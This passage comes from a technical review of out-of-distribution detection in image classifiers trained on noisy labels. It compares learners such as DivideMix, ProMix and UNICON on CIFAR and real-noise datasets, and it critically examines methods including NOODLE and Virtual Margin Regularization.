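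Peng and colleagues trained each learner on noisy labels, froze the network and used energy as the main detection score. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, their near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10, whose trucks resemble CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Their far-OOD images include house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise.

| Learner | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
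|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| L2B | 58.4% | 68.4% | 60.3% |

Six learners have similar accuracy, from 74.6% to 79.3%, but their near-OOD AUROC ranges from 47.8% to 77.4%. RRL accounts for almost all of this range, since the other five are within two points of each other. The far-OOD results are better evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection, because they differ widely even without RRL. ProMix is the most accurate learner but trails UNICON by 12 points on far-OOD detection.

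RRL's results may partly reflect a mismatch between the score and the learner. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, RRL's far-OOD AUROC was 30.8%, so reversing the score would have given 69.2%. The learners ranked almost identically under other scores based on the class outputs, including MSP. But Peng and colleagues leave to future work a full test of distance scores, which were the most robust to noise in tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

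### Whether errors explain the poor detection

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection to "uncertainty collapse", in which misclassified images with low confidence come to have the same scores as OOD images and similar features. To check that noisy labels cause this, rather than difficult images alone, they compared networks trained on clean and noisy labels. For DivideMix, the AUROC for separating errors from OOD images fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the number of errors also fell. Correcting labels during training can therefore reduce the number of errors while making them harder to distinguish from images of unknown classes.

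In the table, DivideMix misclassified 24.4% of the CIFAR-100 test images. According to the decomposition of AUROC, if the AUROC for those errors rose from 50% to 71%, the overall AUROC would rise by about 5 points. DivideMix's far-OOD result would then be 65.5%, still well below UNICON's 76.1%. An AUROC of 50% on the errors would also imply only about 64% on the correctly classified images, so DivideMix's network must have separated those poorly from the far-OOD images as well.

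Errors matter even less on CIFAR-10, where they are few. In one breakdown with 50% label noise, misclassified images with low confidence made up 5.7% of the test set and had an AUROC of about 0.5. Correctly classified images with below-median confidence made up 44.3% and had an AUROC of about 0.7. Compared with perfect detection, the misclassified images lowered overall AUROC by about 3 points and the correctly classified ones by about 13. Uncertainty collapse therefore cannot be the main reason for poor detection in this case, though it may be real.

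The corresponding breakdown for CIFAR-100 with 50% noise looks much worse, with an AUROC of 0.2 on low-confidence errors. But the shares of correct images in that breakdown add up to an accuracy of only about 32%, far below that of any learner in the table, so it is weak evidence about accurate networks.

### Real label errors and conflicting evidence

High accuracy and good detection sometimes go together. Peng and colleagues also trained the learners on datasets with real label errors, including Food-101N (food) and Animal-10N (easily confused animals). The table compares the most accurate learner on each dataset with the one with the best far-OOD AUROC.

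| Training set | Most accurate learner | Its accuracy and AUROC | Best learner for detection | Its accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101N | RRL | 85.0%, 97.7% | RRL | 85.0%, 97.7% |
| Animal-10N | ProMix | 84.1%, 83.0% | UNICON | 71.7%, 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | ProMix | 97.1%, 88.1% | L2B | 89.8%, 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | ProMix | 94.2%, 85.9% | UNICON | 93.7%, 93.7% |
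| CIFAR-100N | PSSCL | 74.2%, 78.0% | L2B | 58.9%, 79.2% |

On Food-101N, RRL was best at both classification and detection, although it was among the worst detectors on CIFAR. The food test may be easy, since the unfamiliar images are digits and textures, which look little like food. ProMix was only 56.9% accurate on Food-101N but had an AUROC of 94.2%. Across all settings, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of about 0.71, so accuracy is a useful guide to detection on average but does not reliably identify the best detector.

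Most of the results come from single training runs, so small differences between learners may be due to chance. Some of the numbers also need checking. All five CIFAR-10 accuracies for DivideMix match those that Li, Socher and Hoi published in 2020 to one decimal place, which would be unlikely if Peng and colleagues had measured them again. If they copied these accuracies, the accuracy and AUROC figures for DivideMix come from different networks. For five of the six learners tested on CIFAR-10N, the AUROC is also exactly the same for two different sets of training labels, even though the accuracy differs.

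Al Azad and Ibrahim ran a separate test, which gave more favourable results for correction. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The next table gives each method's average AUROC over six collections of unfamiliar images, using the nearest-neighbour score throughout.

| Training method | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 93.1% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
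| DivideMix | 86.7% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Learned transition matrix | 96.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| Co-teaching | 68.7% | 56.2% | 56.4% |

DivideMix worsened detection at 10% noise but improved it by 4 points at 50%. Learning a transition matrix along with the classifier helped at all three noise rates. Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss images for each other, did badly throughout. The choice of correction method evidently matters more than whether one is used at all.

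The transition matrix usually helped with human errors too, but less reliably. It raised AUROC by 0.3 to 2.3 points on four of the five noisy CIFAR-10N label sets, and from 77.0% to 92.8% on Animal-10N. With the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, however, the learned matrix lowered AUROC from 92.9% to 89.7% and accuracy from 80.8% to 76.3%. It also lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100N, from 86.5% to 85.4%. Al Azad and Ibrahim suggest that a matrix is harder to estimate when there are many classes.

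The comparison probably underrates DivideMix. In Al Azad and Ibrahim's CIFAR-10N experiments, it was 73% to 81% accurate, and even with the original labels it reached only 81.2%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. Li, Socher and Hoi reported 94.6% for DivideMix with half the labels randomised. They trained for 300 epochs, while Al Azad and Ibrahim trained for 100 in these experiments, so Al Azad and Ibrahim's networks may not have finished learning.

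Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that correcting the loss does not clean the features enough for OOD detection. Their own method, NOODLE, adds a penalty on the features. If a network separates ten classes cleanly, its features should lie mostly along about ten directions. NOODLE finds the main directions in each batch and penalises whatever part of an image's features lies outside them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda\sum_j \left\|h_j - QQ^\top h_j\right\|$$

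where $h_j$ is the feature vector of image $j$ and the columns of $Q$ are the main directions. With the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, NOODLE reached an AUROC of 93.8%, only 0.9 points above the network without correction. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform noise, from 92.3% to 95.7%, but learning a transition matrix without the feature penalty had already reached 95.1%.

### Virtual Margin Regularization

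Another possible fix is to train the network to give unfamiliar images a higher energy. This requires examples of unfamiliar images, and suitable ones can be hard to find. *GAMR* (2026) describes an alternative called virtual outlier synthesis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and samples artificial outliers from it. The outliers are feature vectors, so the method doesn't require collecting unfamiliar images. *GAMR* applies it to training on noisy labels, and Peng and colleagues use it to improve OOD detection after such training.

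Their method, Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR), works alongside an existing learner. The learner first selects images whose labels it treats as reliable. VMR creates artificial outliers in unlikely regions of the feature space or near the borders between classes, then adds a loss that pushes their energy away from that of the reliable images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outliers}}$$

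For example, if huskies and wolves form two clusters of features, VMR may place an outlier in the gap between them. Training then raises the energy there, which makes it easier to flag an unfamiliar animal whose features fall in the gap. VMR does not relabel any images, and the detector still uses the ordinary energy score.

Peng and colleagues tested VMR mainly with PSSCL. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images.

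| Label noise | Far-OOD AUROC, PSSCL | Far-OOD AUROC, with VMR | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 93.4% | 95.8% | +0.8 |
| 50% uniform | 92.3% | 95.9% | +0.7 |
| 80% uniform | 87.8% | 91.0% | +2.2 |
| 40% flipped to particular classes | 87.5% | 93.7% | +0.5 |
| Human errors, majority vote | 82.6% | 96.2% | +1.6 |
| Human errors, noisiest labels | 84.0% | 93.7% | +2.5 |

VMR improved detection in every row without lowering accuracy. At 50% uniform noise, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the ID images, the detector missed 26.4% of far-OOD images without VMR and 19.6% with it.

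The gains are too large to come only from separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones better. At 50% uniform noise, PSSCL misclassified just 4.4% of the test images. Raising the AUROC for those images from 50% to 100% would add 2.2 points to the overall AUROC, but VMR added 3.6. With the majority-vote labels, the misclassified images could account for a gain of at most 3.5 points, but the actual gain was 13.6. VMR must also have made correctly classified images easier to distinguish from unfamiliar ones, which is useful but differs from the repair that Peng and colleagues set out to test.

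VMR improved far-OOD detection more consistently than near-OOD detection, which is a serious limitation for a classifier that has to tell known animals from a similar unknown one. The table also leaves out CIFAR-100, where several learners were worst at detecting far-OOD images. PSSCL was already one of the better detectors on CIFAR-10, so testing VMR with DivideMix or RRL would show more clearly whether it can fix poor OOD detection.
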